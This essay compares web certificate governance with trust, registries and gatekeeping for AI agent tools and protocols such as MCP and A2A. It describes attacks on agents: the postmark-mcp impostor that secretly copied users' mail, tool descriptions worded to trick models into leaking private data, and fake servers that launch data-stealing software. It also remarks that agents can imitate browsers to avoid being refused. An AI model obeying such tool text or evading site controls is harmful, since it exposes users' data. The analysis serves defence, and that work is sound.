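On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling rested on the finding that Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon directly, so new evidence about those servers could reopen the question. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

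Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That is a reasonable position for a business, but Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised pages it builds for each shopper, a commercial objection that has little to do with safety. Digiday quotes an analyst, Juozas Kaziukėnas, who thinks that if AI shopping is the future, Amazon wants to build it itself. According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said he expects the company to work with outside agents eventually, on its own terms.

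### How much leverage the gatekeepers have

A site controls only its own pages, so no single site has anything like Chrome's reach. Losing access to Amazon would hurt any shopping assistant, but if a small shop refuses an agent, the agent will probably buy from a competitor.

The bigger weakness is that sites can't refuse every unsigned request, whereas Chrome can refuse every certificate that lacks timestamps. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so a site that refused unsigned ones would turn away nearly all its customers. An agent that expects to be refused therefore does better to imitate a browser than to sign. Signing makes sense only if sites offer something in return, such as higher request limits or fewer tests to prove the visitor is human.

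Cloudflare can offer this across many sites at once, so it has more leverage than any single shop. But its power depends partly on those sites, which are its customers and can set other rules or leave.

The card networks could do the most to keep out unregistered agents, if they chose to. In 2015 they moved American shops to chip cards largely by making shops without chip readers liable for losses on counterfeit cards that banks had previously covered. They could make shops liable in the same way for disputed orders from unregistered agents. That would give shops a reason to turn these agents away, though they would first need to be able to recognise them.

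### Do the lists favour large agent makers?

Agent Community, a site that campaigns for agents to have their own identities, calls Cloudflare's list useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers but gatekeeping for the rest of the web. It objects that applicants needed a minimum amount of traffic and could be dropped from the list when they had little or no traffic. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* did require more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so a start-up with 50 customers who each sent ten requests a day would not have qualified. Cloudflare said it couldn't find smaller agents in its sampled data. The current rules don't mention the threshold.

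The IETF group had the same worry from the beginning. An early version of its charter, *DRAFT Charter*, warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of automated visitors and asked for particular attention to barriers facing new visitors. The approved charter asks the group only to take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks". Cloudflare helped write the signature scheme, and it already keeps a leading list, filters traffic for the sites that use the list, and votes on the AAIF's board.

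The counterargument is that sites need some way to refuse abuse. Bandara and colleagues cite Cloudflare's finding that in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. Signatures also help small operators in one respect, because any of them can publish a key, while dedicated internet addresses are expensive to buy and maintain.

Abuse is a strong reason to block crawlers but a weaker reason to block shopping agents, which may bring the site a paying customer. Bandara and colleagues, who want agents to have the same access as the people they represent, propose that sites limit the rate of requests instead of blocking all agents. Such a limit treats agents from large companies and start-ups alike, as long as the site can tell senders apart.

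*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site separate wanted traffic from unwanted and enforce rate limits without linking a request to a particular sender. The Web Bot Auth group gave this proposal and the signature scheme 40 minutes each on the agenda for its July 2026 meeting. Anonymous admission would suit a newspaper worried about traffic volume better than a shop that wants to know whose agent placed a bad order.

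## Whether logs, expiry and revocation would work for agent tools

An authority that issues an ordinary web certificate vouches only that the applicant controlled a domain name on a certain day. Software can test this in seconds, and the answer is the same for every visitor. Someone who connects an agent to a tool needs to know that the tool will do its job and nothing else. No quick test can show this, and the answer can change after a reviewer has approved the tool.

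The developer may rewrite the program, but the tool's safety also depends on the model that uses it. An agent picks tools by reading their descriptions, so wording that one model ignores may trick another into giving away private data. Bucknall and colleagues compare such tricks to phishing, except that people's susceptibility to scams hardly changes, while AI companies update their models frequently. A new model may resist the old tricks but be vulnerable to others, so a reviewer who tests a tool with the current model can't be sure how it will work with the next one.

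### The Postmark impostor

The unofficial Postmark server appeared on npm, the package library, in September 2025 as postmark-mcp. Postmark had no part in it and had not yet published its own server there. The first fifteen versions worked as promised, and the secret copying began with version 1.0.16.

According to Postmark's notice, the developer built trust over those 15 versions, but this took only about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The package was gone from npm by 25 September. The Stack reports that this happened after the security firm Koi, which found the hidden copying, contacted the developer.

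A public log of tool descriptions would not have caught this change. Snyk, a security company, compared the last legitimate version with 1.0.18 and found one notable difference, a line of code that added the extra recipient. An agent reading the tool's description would not have noticed a change.

A log of the code itself would have recorded a new fingerprint for version 1.0.16. But every legitimate update also produces a new fingerprint, so the entry would have shown only that the code had changed, and someone would still have had to read it to find out how. npm already let anyone download and compare the versions, yet the malicious ones stayed up for about eight days.

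The log would have helped more after the discovery. The package disappeared from npm, and outsiders can still study the code because Snyk kept a copy. An append-only log would have preserved at least the package's fingerprints, so companies could check which version their staff had run. The developer's version numbers were unreliable, since release 1.0.18 reported its version to host applications as 1.0.0.

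The official MCP Registry's check on names would have stopped the impostor from publishing under Postmark's domain, but he could still have published the same program under his own name, as many honest developers of unofficial tools do. The check also gives no protection if a genuine developer turns dishonest or has an account stolen.

### A public log of versions and descriptions

A counterpart to Certificate Transparency would need to record each release's publisher, a fingerprint of the program and the full text of its tool definitions. The log would return a signed timestamp, and host applications would refuse to run a version without one. No host appears to require anything like this today.

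Developers would be the best readers of such a log. A site owner who searches the certificate logs only has to look for certificates he never requested, and a developer could just as easily spot a release she never made. If a thief had taken over her account, she would find out this way and could ask host makers to block the release.

Strangers would have a harder job because they would have to judge whether a change was harmful. Security firms already scan packages, and software can do much of the reading. But Snyk's free scanner for MCP servers looks mainly for instructions hidden in tool descriptions, and Snyk concedes that the Postmark attack was of a different kind.

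The log would also miss some changes altogether:

- Many MCP servers run on their developers' own machines. Outsiders can record what the server reports about its tools, but they can't confirm which program is running. OpenAI's daily comparison of tool definitions has the same gap.
- A downloaded program usually fetches other components when someone installs it. Snyk's listing for the Postmark impostor names five, and for each of them the installer could accept a newer compatible release. The same logged version could therefore install different software a week later. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that the security firm Corelight saw this happen in tests, where servers that administrators had fixed to one version silently pulled in new components. A useful log would have to list every component with its exact version.
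- Some malicious servers do their damage before the agent uses any tool. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes programs that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched data-stealing software on Windows before the first tool call. Their tool descriptions hardly mattered.

The number of entries could also be a problem. The official registry accepts repeated entries for the same server, and automated builds create many of them. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* counted 64.7 million server entries for only 1,691 distinct packages. The ratio is so extreme that the count may be wrong, but a log that accepted every automated build would still make the entries worth reading hard to find. Certificate logs remain usable with huge numbers of entries because each reader searches for only a few names.

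### Approvals that expire

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit how long a mistake can last. A host maker or an employer could do the same with tools by approving each one for, say, 90 days, then switching it off until it passed a new review. The record of each review would show what the reviewer looked at and when.

Expiring approvals would have done little about the Postmark impostor, which turned malicious within two days. Under a 90-day approval, it could have copied mail for another 88 days. Many tools change in less than 90 days. PromptArmor found that more than a third of the connectors it tracked changed in about six weeks. It makes more sense to tie the approval to a version, as Anthropic does with plugins, so that it ends when the tool changes. But this only works if the host can detect the change, and it often can't when the developer runs the server.

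Expiry dates work better for checking identity. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security examined 15,465 indexed MCP servers and found no sign that the marketplaces listing them had vetted them. Some of the servers were on expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain can run a server at the old address, and agents that still have that address may connect to it. A host that repeated the domain check every few weeks would notice the change of owner, just as frequent certificate renewal does for websites.

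Website owners can manage 47-day certificates because software repeats the domain check for them with almost no effort, but a second review of a tool's behavior takes nearly as much work as the first. If hosts instead asked users to approve each tool again every month, most would probably click yes without looking.

A waiting period might do more good than an expiry date. If a host had refused any version less than 14 days old, nobody who relied on it would have received the last malicious Postmark release, which was eight days old when the package disappeared. The rule works only if somebody else examines new versions during the wait, and it delays urgent security fixes unless the host makes exceptions for them.

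Expiry is easier to apply to credentials, such as the access tokens a server needs to open a user's account at another service, because a token can carry an end date that software checks automatically. A thief who steals a one-hour token has at most an hour to use it. But expiry doesn't stop a dishonest tool that the user still has switched on, because the tool keeps receiving new tokens.

### Revocation across copied catalogues

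Something close to a revocation list for packages already exists. OSV is a public database of software vulnerabilities that any program can read automatically. Its entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) names the impostor package and gives 1.0.16 as the version in which the malicious behavior began. OSV published the entry on 26 September 2025, the day after researchers found that the package was gone from npm.

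The list does not stop copies that are already installed unless something on the computer checks it. Host applications start local servers themselves, so they could check each server against the list first and refuse to run a listed version. To avoid revealing which tools a person uses, the host could download the whole list of malicious MCP packages, which should be far smaller than the lists of revoked certificates that browsers struggled with.

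Catalogues that copy the official registry could use the same short list of withdrawn servers. At present, a deleted entry may survive for hours in copies of copies. A catalogue that checked the list every few minutes could hide the entry long before its next full update. The registry's policy is only that copiers are expected to act, so the MCP project would have to require these checks, or host makers would have to refuse catalogues that didn't make them.

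The registry also has to protect its own records. PolicyLayer's *MCP Registry OIDC Token Replay* describes a flaw, since fixed, in the official registry software. Proof of identity meant for one copy of the registry also worked at another, so someone running a rogue copy could have gained other people's publishing rights. Any service that can quickly approve or cancel tools for millions of users will attract attackers.

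Some installations bypass every catalogue. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install retired servers, with serious flaws that nobody will fix, because the servers appear in the agents' training data. Deleting a server from a catalogue doesn't change what a model has learned, so either the package library has to stop supplying the server or the host has to refuse to run it.

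### Signed agent cards in A2A

A2A has adopted digital signatures from the web certificate system, but not certificate authorities. In version 1.0, the maker of an agent can sign its agent card. An agent that receives the card can fetch the maker's public key and confirm that nobody has altered the text since it was signed.

Signing a travel company's card is most useful when an assistant finds the card in a catalogue run by someone else, because the signature shows that the catalogue has not changed it. If the assistant fetches the card directly from the company's website, the site's ordinary certificate already protects it.

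The signature can't show that the card is true. A travel agent may exceed the customer's price limit after promising, in a validly signed card, to respect it. Signing is also optional, and A2A has no common list of trusted signers, so each client has to decide whose keys to accept. For an unknown company, that probably means trusting whoever controls its web address, as with Web Bot Auth.

### Drafts that copy the certificate model

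Several people have gone further and proposed giving every agent its own certificate. Anyone can publish such a proposal through the IETF as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone replaces it. Publication does not mean the IETF endorses the proposal.

*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) is probably the most ambitious proposal. Its certificates would normally last one hour and would list the tools an agent may use and how much it may spend. An agent that delegated work to another could pass on only a narrower set of powers. The draft also proposes public logs modelled on Certificate Transparency.

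Sharif tries to certify behavior too, through a trust score from 0 to 100. The score falls over time unless the agent keeps earning good reports. If an agent starts at 70 and loses 5 points an hour, it reaches 60 after two hours:

70 − (2 × 5) = 60.

A bank that demands at least 60 would turn it away soon afterwards.

The score looks precise, but the draft lets issuers leave out how they calculated it. One authority might give an agent 80 and another might give the same agent 40. Agent makers would have good reason to choose the most generous authority, an option careless website owners once had, and competition among authorities would push scores up.

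Hood (2026) stays closer to the web model in *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension*, inviting existing authorities such as DigiCert and Let's Encrypt to issue the certificates. They would last up to 90 days, name the person or company responsible for the agent, and list the kinds of action the agent may take. Network equipment could then block requests outside that list without reading their contents. Hood describes a public log but leaves the checking of its timestamps to a later revision of the draft, and tells recipients not to rely on them until then.

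Neither draft has any official standing. Sharif's did not belong to any IETF working group and was due to expire on 10 October 2026. Hood's is an independent submission that expires on 30 December. More important, no company with as much reach as a browser maker has committed to refusing agents without such certificates.

The list of permitted actions is their best idea because it limits harm without anyone having to predict an agent's behavior. An agent allowed only to read a calendar can't send mail, whatever its model outputs. But sending mail was a legitimate function of the Postmark impostor, so permission to send it would have covered the hidden copies too.

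### What the registration study found

MCP shows how hard it is to add security to a protocol already in use. Its first version, in November 2024, had no authentication requirement for remote servers. The second adopted OAuth, which lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing the password.

OAuth normally requires an application to be registered with a server in advance. This was impractical for MCP, which had thousands of servers and many host applications, so its specification recommended dynamic registration, in which hosts register themselves. Each server's developer had to prevent strangers from abusing this.

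*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 3,233, or about 41 per cent, required no authentication. Most of the sampled open servers were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 of a company's customer records.

Another 2,428 servers used OAuth, and 1,118 of those offered dynamic registration. Removing duplicates and servers that could not be tested left 119. All of them had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6 per cent) had a flaw in registration. These servers generally registered new programs without checking them properly, so an attacker could pose as a trusted program or gain access to an account by deceiving a user.

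The 96.6 per cent figure covers only servers that offered dynamic registration and that outsiders could test, not all MCP servers. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which are probably safer than average. Still, nearly every developer in the sample made similar mistakes, so dynamic registration itself is partly to blame. It is meant to let unknown clients register, and ordinary developers had to work out which ones to refuse.

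### How MCP retires old methods

MCP's maintainers reached a similar conclusion. Since November 2025 they have preferred that the host application publish a description of itself at a web address it controls, where the server reads it. This method relies on control of a domain, which web certificates can confirm.

Until this summer the project had no formal process for removing features, and Surtani acknowledged that breaking changes could arrive without warning. The July 2026 version introduced a policy that normally requires at least 12 months' notice before a feature is removed. For urgent security problems the minimum is 90 days, according to *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It* (Nwodo, 2026).

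The history of access rules comes from Zhou and colleagues up to 2025, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives the latest step.

| Version | Change to the rules on access |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirement for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth adopted, with dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that an access token was meant for them |
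| November 2025 | New registration method preferred, old one kept as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Old method marked for removal, in July 2027 at the earliest |

The maintainers put dynamic registration on the ordinary 12-month schedule, so it will remain in the specification for at least 28 months after its introduction, and the core maintainers may keep it longer. As of July, they had not removed any feature under the policy.

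A year's notice is reasonable for most features, because developers need time to change their software, but it is generous for a method with this record. The project has shown it can make disruptive changes. Its July version broke compatibility in several places, largely to make big services easier to run (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Removing the old method from the specification won't turn it off on servers that already use it. Even if Claude and ChatGPT stopped using it, an attacker could still contact those servers directly. Host makers would have to refuse to connect to any server that still offered the method, which would give developers a reason to turn it off.

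Agent tools rarely have a retirement plan. Nwodo describes companies that add a new version of a tool, leave the old one running so that nothing breaks, and forget about it. The old tool keeps returning slightly wrong answers, and nobody can say who is responsible for it. Nwodo advises giving every tool an owner, a version and a published end date. An employer could enforce this by dropping any tool that lacks them from its allowlist.

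### Who must guard local launches

OX Security and Anthropic disagreed in April 2026 over where to restrict the commands that start local servers. OX wanted the restriction in the official developer kits, but Anthropic left that protection to the makers of host applications.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* estimates that the problem reaches more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. These are weak measures, because many downloads are repeats and a product is at risk only if outsiders can influence its settings. The firm's tests are better evidence. OX ran commands on six live services and listed ten affected products, only three of which had a patch when it published.

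It proposed four changes, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a security blogger's account:

1. Hosts would start only servers described in a manifest, a fixed file that says what to run.
2. The kits would block high-risk commands by default.
3. Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using variable settings.
4. Catalogues would demand manifests signed by developers whose identity somebody had verified.

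Anthropic declined. According to Model Context Protocol's summary of the project's security policy, a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it. The kit is not a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what a program can reach, so anyone who needs one has to supply it.

ARMO, another security company, defended this view by pointing to other programming tools. Since about 2015, Jupyter, a notebook program popular with data scientists, has also started local programs from a settings file, and nobody treats that as a critical flaw.

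The policy is right that a kit can't tell a good command from a bad one. But the ten products suggest that many developers didn't realise how much protection they had to add, and each product then needed its own repair. OX's third proposal looks like the best compromise because it would leave servers with fixed commands alone and make developers think before letting outside input into the settings. The fourth would copy the certificate model, including its usual limit that a verified developer can still sign a malicious program.

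### How encryption spread across the web

The web had a similar problem for longer. HTTPS, the technology for encrypting web pages, existed by the late 1990s, and the IETF published the specification in 2000. For years mainly financial sites used it, because the payment card industry required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not encrypt by default, according to research that Bucknall and colleagues cite. Certificates cost money, even experts found the set-up difficult, and sites that did not encrypt faced no direct penalty.

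Other improvements have spread just as slowly. IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, dates from 1998 and reaches about half of users. DNSSEC, which protects the directory of domain names against forgery, dates from 2005 and still has less than 10% adoption.

Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with finally making encryption normal. Let's Encrypt supplied free certificates and easy-to-use software, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the American government required all its websites to support encryption by the end of 2016. It probably helped that free certificates came before the warnings, which would have been much harder on small sites if their owners had still had to buy certificates and install them by hand.

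For MCP, Bucknall and colleagues propose counterparts to all three: warnings in the developer kits, free tools that scan and certify servers, and purchasing rules under which large companies or government agencies accept only certified servers for critical work. But nobody has yet defined what counts as a certified server, whereas a browser could detect immediately whether a page used encryption.

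Some MCP checks are nearly as simple. A host can automatically check whether a server asks for a login, whether it still offers dynamic registration, and whether its publisher controls the domain in its name. It can also compare a downloaded program with a logged fingerprint. Once free tools make these problems easy for developers to fix, host makers could begin by warning about them, though a service that holds no private data, such as a weather service, may not need a login. Large buyers could then write the same checks into their contracts, as the card industry did with encryption long before ordinary websites adopted it.

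## How private gatekeeping goes wrong

If host makers start warning users about unsafe tools, or refusing to connect to them, they will gain more of the kind of power over tools that browser makers have over certificate authorities. Browser makers have mostly used that power well, but it has still caused five kinds of problems on the web. Host makers face all five, some in a worse form.

### Judging one's competitors

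Google makes a browser and also runs a certificate authority, Google Trust Services. By June 2026 it was issuing 13.5 per cent of web certificates, according to TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026), which relies on Cloudflare's data. Grindal and colleagues are therefore wrong about Google when they trust browser makers with the root stores partly because these companies "do not participate in the CA market".

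Google first got into Mozilla's root store by buying two roots from the certificate authority GlobalSign. In 2018 it asked Mozilla to admit four more, which GlobalSign had created and handed over two years earlier. Thayer (2018) reviewed the application for Mozilla in *Google Trust Services Root Inclusion Request* and found several faults, which Google corrected. One was a domain-checking method in Google's published practices that the rules no longer allowed. Mozilla then invited public comment for three weeks and received none.

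Three days after Mozilla closed the discussion, Jake Weisz, who described himself as a layman, called the request a disaster. He argued that Google could already put an authority out of business through Chrome and Android, and would now profit from doing so. He called Google "judge, jury, and executioner", the same charge a reader had made against Mozilla over DigiNotar. Thayer replied that Firefox's decisions still mattered because most websites care about losing even 1 per cent of their visitors. That is true of an ordinary shop's website, but Firefox could hardly stop opening Gmail, as Weisz pointed out, and another participant noted that Google gave Mozilla a good deal of money.

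Jeremy Rowley, who worked for the rival authority DigiCert, thought Weisz's fear was reasonable. He wrote that nobody should expect Google to remove its own authority, though he had not found Google unreasonable towards authorities that reported their faults promptly. Others defended the request, arguing that Chrome relied on the operating system's root store, so Google needed Microsoft's approval to be trusted on Windows and Apple's on a Mac. That safeguard weakened in September 2022, when Google launched Chrome's own root program.

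A gatekeeper can also gain from a rule that treats everyone alike. In 2018 Google's certificate authority already limited its certificates to 365 days. A year later Google asked the Forum to impose a limit of 398 days, which would have forced many of its competitors to change their business but required no change from its own authority. The limit was a good idea, and Let's Encrypt, which had nothing to sell, had supported it since 2017. Still, an outsider can't easily tell whether a gatekeeper wants a rule for safety or because the rule is easy for it to follow.

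Mozilla's public bug tracker gives outsiders one useful check on Google's certificate authority. In April 2021, agwa-bugs complained there that the authority kept answering incident reports late or not at all (*Google Trust Services*, 2021). It had left one request for information open for seven months. Ryan Hurst, replying for Google, explained that only a few employees handled public questions and that leave and other work had got in the way. His critics found that Google had promised in 2019 to hold a regular meeting to prevent such delays, and had already blamed leave in 2020. One of them listed measures that Sectigo had adopted after similar trouble and asked why Google's plan lacked most of them.

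Google's certificate authority therefore faced the same sort of questioning as Entrust did later. But Chrome's root program had not yet launched, so the episode doesn't show whether Google's staff would be as strict with another Google business as with an outside company.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a sharper conflict of interest. Their employees help maintain MCP, their directories determine which tools most users see, and their products compete with some of those tools. Bucknall and colleagues found no conflict-of-interest policy at the AAIF. OpenAI's terms bar developers from using the requests their apps receive from ChatGPT to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. Root programs, by contrast, mainly regulate how an authority issues certificates, not what else it might build.

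Placement in an app directory matters as much as admission to it, because few people look for a tool they have never heard of. In the forum thread *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, someone who appeared to work at OpenAI described the directory's listings as "fairly manual" and said the company was looking for a fair way to show apps to users. A developer suggested user ratings and rankings based on actual use. Either would be easier for outsiders to check than manual choices by a company with its own products to promote.

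No public case seems to show a host maker removing a tool to protect its own product. The closest is Amazon's blocking of Meta's shopping assistant, but Amazon was acting as a shop, not a host. Host makers can also reasonably argue that an assistant with poor tools will lose users to a better one. This argument holds as long as several hosts have many users, but it offers little reassurance to a tool maker whose customers all use ChatGPT.

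Anyone can watch for abuse by keeping dated copies of the directories. If tools tend to disappear from the directories or their main pages within a few months of the host maker launching its own versions of them, the host maker should have to explain why.

### When a member is too big to remove

In 2015, Google caught Symantec improperly issuing web certificates. Symantec had issued nearly a third of all valid certificates at the time, and browsers took three years to withdraw trust in them. According to Grindal and colleagues, some browser representatives felt that Symantec considered itself too big to discipline.

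Let's Encrypt has grown much bigger. TechnologyChecker puts its share at 54.5 per cent of web certificates in June 2026, while W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) found it on 60.7 per cent of all websites in January 2026. ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports in its annual letter that the number of sites served rose from 492 million to 762 million in a year. These figures measure different things, but at any of these sizes Let's Encrypt would be very hard to replace.

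Suppose a browser maker set a cut-off date for Let's Encrypt tomorrow. Existing certificates would go on working for up to 90 days, and by then every site would need another authority. If the sites switched at an even pace, with one certificate each, the number switching would be

762 million ÷ 90 ≈ 8.5 million a day.

On its busiest days, Let's Encrypt issues about ten million certificates. If it had to be replaced, its rivals would immediately have to issue nearly that many more a day, and many sites would probably switch to Google. Once certificates last 45 days, the daily number will rise to about 17 million. Shorter lifetimes make it easier for customers to leave a small authority, but they leave less time to replace one as large as Let's Encrypt.

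On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates to everyone, a small demonstration of this dependence. VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026) reports that the halt lasted from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC. It barely affected websites, because their existing certificates still worked and renewal software normally starts a month before a 90-day certificate expires. With a 45-day certificate, the software will start about 15 days before, which is enough for an outage of a few hours but not for a dispute that lasts weeks.

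The halt also reflects well on Let's Encrypt, which stopped voluntarily as soon as it learned of a possible fault. Grindal and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which the three largest issuers, including Let's Encrypt, had signed 80 per cent of the certificates and made almost no errors. A few large, automated authorities are easier to watch than dozens of small ones, and the shift towards them has probably improved most of the web's certificates. The danger is that this depends on the largest authority staying careful, and the threat that keeps smaller authorities careful is less believable against Let's Encrypt.

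Under Google's newest rules, the Chrome Root Program will keep at most two roots for each owner from September 2027, to reduce the number of keys that an attacker could steal. Each owner can still issue any number of certificates.

It is even harder to see who could punish a leading host application. If ChatGPT stopped asking for users' consent before acting, the AAIF could object, but OpenAI sits on its board. The other host makers have no control over what ChatGPT's users install. Slack could refuse to serve it, but a small tool maker that did the same would lose customers and achieve nothing. Large websites could block its agents, as Amazon has blocked Meta's, and employers could forbid staff to use it. Apple and Google could drop the app from their phone stores, but ChatGPT would still work on the web, and Google sells a rival assistant.

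This failure is so far only a prediction about agent protocols, because no leading host seems to have openly defied MCP's central requirements. The easiest way for a host to do so would be to ignore a rule until the rule changed. Outsiders could check the specification's public history for requirements that became optional soon after a big host failed to meet them.

A similar test applies to browser makers. Nobody can grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements, but Google can grant them to some of its own rules "on a case-by-case basis". For instance, it may keep an owner's third root after the deadline. If the extra time went mainly to the largest authorities, that would suggest size protects them.

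### Who pays and who votes

When the Forum or a browser maker changes a rule, website owners do most of the work, and users bear most of the risk if the rule is bad. Neither group votes. Grindal and colleagues say this is because they are so numerous and have so little in common.

Even a vote wouldn't help people who can't attend meetings. Grindal and colleagues counted 553 people from 123 organisations in the Forum's public minutes, the great majority of whom had attended fewer than 20 meetings. A handful, mostly from large certificate authorities or Mozilla, had attended more than two thirds of the meetings. About 60 per cent of the participants came from firms based in the United States, and most of the rest from Europe or East Asia. A hospital in Nairobi whose old equipment can't renew certificates automatically has to hope that its certificate authority will raise the problem.

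MCP's developers had a similar experience this summer. MCP began as a lasting connection between one application and a program on the same computer (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). The July version dropped lasting connections, which made it easier to spread work across many machines. *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) says the new version "marks a break" with the earlier standard, particularly for services that run on many machines. Big services gained the most, but anyone whose server relied on lasting connections will eventually have to rewrite part of it.

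Some of the changes undo developers' recent work. Arcade, which sells software for managing connections between agents and tools, points out that MCP has moved "tasks", a feature for long-running jobs, out of the core specification. Developers who had built it into their servers now have to migrate.

In October the Agentic AI Foundation announced 7 new gold members, 33 silver members and 18 associates. The silver members and associates, 51 of the 58, joined at levels without a board seat. (The same announcement gives the total as 60.) The associates include the Mozilla Corporation, which votes in the CA/Browser Forum and runs one of the most respected root programs, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's standards agency. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, said the new members want to know "who is accountable when [an agent] acts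 on their behalf", but most of them will have no vote when the board considers that question.

One defence of this arrangement is its results. Bucknall and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist Scharpf, for whom a decision can be legitimate because the people it affects had a say in it, or because it serves them well. The web's rules do quite well on the second test. According to ISRG, 39 per cent of page loads were encrypted when Let's Encrypt started, and the figure is now over 95 per cent in many parts of the world. Users got this without voting for it. However, free certificates contributed at least as much to the increase as the Forum did.

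Tool makers have weaker indirect representation than users and website owners have on the web. Some of the eight platinum companies build MCP servers themselves and would notice a change that required a lot of work, but they have large engineering teams, and an update that takes them a week might end a volunteer's project. The results are also not yet clear enough to justify the process. Bucknall and colleagues decline to judge whether the AAIF's decisions serve the public, and they add, following the political scientist Schmidt, that a closed process can undermine confidence even in good results.

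This failure has already happened in agent protocols, at least in a mild form. To see whether it is getting worse, an outsider could count how many of MCP's accepted proposals came from people outside the eight platinum companies, and how often the maintainers answered objections from small developers. A2A's founders planned to settle the permanent make-up of its committee around now. If the eight founding companies simply keep their temporary seats, that would be another sign that the problem is getting worse.

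### Gatekeepers that drift apart

Browser makers share the Forum's rules but keep separate root stores because, according to Grindal and colleagues, each wants to control the risks in its own products. Their lists differ as a result. Microsoft trusted more than 300 roots in 2016 and just under 250 in 2023, when Apple and Mozilla were down to about 150 each. Some of the authorities that only Microsoft trusted belonged to governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Switzerland.

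A longer list is riskier, and in 2018 the risk from Microsoft's list extended beyond its own software. Chrome on Windows still used that list, so its users trusted "various obscure Government CAs" that Microsoft had approved, as Nick Lamb told Weisz during the argument over Google's roots. Chrome has since switched to its own root store. Microsoft may have good reasons for its longer list. Perhaps offices and ministries need Windows to work with their government's systems.

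The differences between browsers' lists of trusted certificate authorities are shrinking, but they have some value. If there were only one list, an authority rejected by the list's owner would have no alternative, and nobody could compare the owner's decisions with anyone else's. Chunghwa Telecom's certificates still worked in Safari and Edge after Chrome rejected them, which helped its customers a little and showed that Google's judgement was not the only possible one.

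Agent protocols can split into incompatible versions in two ways. Someone could fork MCP, though the fork would have trouble finding users and backers. The more likely danger is that everyone keeps the name MCP while each host adds features that work nowhere else.

OpenAI supports MCP Apps, the shared standard for showing charts and forms inside a conversation, but already adds its own optional functions. OpenAI's *Reference* advises developers to use the shared standard wherever it offers an equivalent. According to OpenAI's list of changes, ChatGPT became compatible with the standard in February 2026 and gained functions of its own in March, including one that lets a tool's display pick files from the user's ChatGPT library. A tool that relies on that function works only in ChatGPT.

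Developers sometimes have little choice but to use a company's private format. In *MCP Apps open standard migration*, a developer describes trying to use only the shared standard and failing in two places. In one, the developer used the standard to declare the web addresses from which a tool may load images and other files, but the addresses didn't appear after publication until the developer repeated them in OpenAI's private format. This may have been a temporary fault rather than a policy.

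Hosts can also differ in which parts of the official protocol they adopt. The July version of MCP created a formal track for extensions, which are additions that no host has to support. That month, Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* listed 11 products. All of them supported MCP Apps, but only one supported an extension that lets a company control its staff's access centrally, and none supported another that lets programs log in to servers without a person present. Hosts may handle access control and login in their own ways, and volunteers maintain the table, so it may be incomplete. But the pattern is consistent with hosts adopting features that users can see before features that administrators need.

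By December the official table had grown more complicated, with notes that some products support only part of a Model Context Protocol extension called Events, which can deliver messages in three ways. Products also differ in which version of the core protocol they use. In August, a few weeks after Anthropic said it was rolling out the new version, the software company Zuplo listed Claude's connectors as still using the older way of opening a connection.

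Under the new rules, the core maintainers must approve the first version of an official extension but don't have to review later ones, so its authors can make breaking changes whenever they like. Arcade predicts that popular hosts will soon publish competing extensions for the same job, such as remembering facts about the user, and that developers will have to support each one. Arcade has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells a product that hides such differences from developers.

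The harm would include lost protections for users as well as extra work. Arcade's own example is an email tool that shows users a draft before sending it. In a host that lacks the extension, the tool still works but doesn't show the draft, so users lose that protection without notice.

However, shared standards often improve through private additions. A company tries out an idea in its own product, and if developers like it, other companies adopt it. Keeping the shared core small and stable also spares developers from absorbing every experiment. But the useful experiments should eventually become common property. An outsider could check this by tracking how long each function that exists only in ChatGPT, or only in Claude, takes to reach the shared specification. A growing list of functions that never reach it would be a bad sign.

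### Checking what is easy to check

Browser makers often act on faults that hurt nobody. Google's certificate authority was in trouble in 2021 for late replies. HARICA had to revoke thousands of harmless certificates over a date in its own policy. In May, Let's Encrypt stopped serving more than half of the web because a few certificates connecting its old roots to its new ones lacked the field that lists a certificate's permitted uses. According to mySites.guru (2026), Let's Encrypt replaced those certificates and didn't have to revoke any website's certificate.

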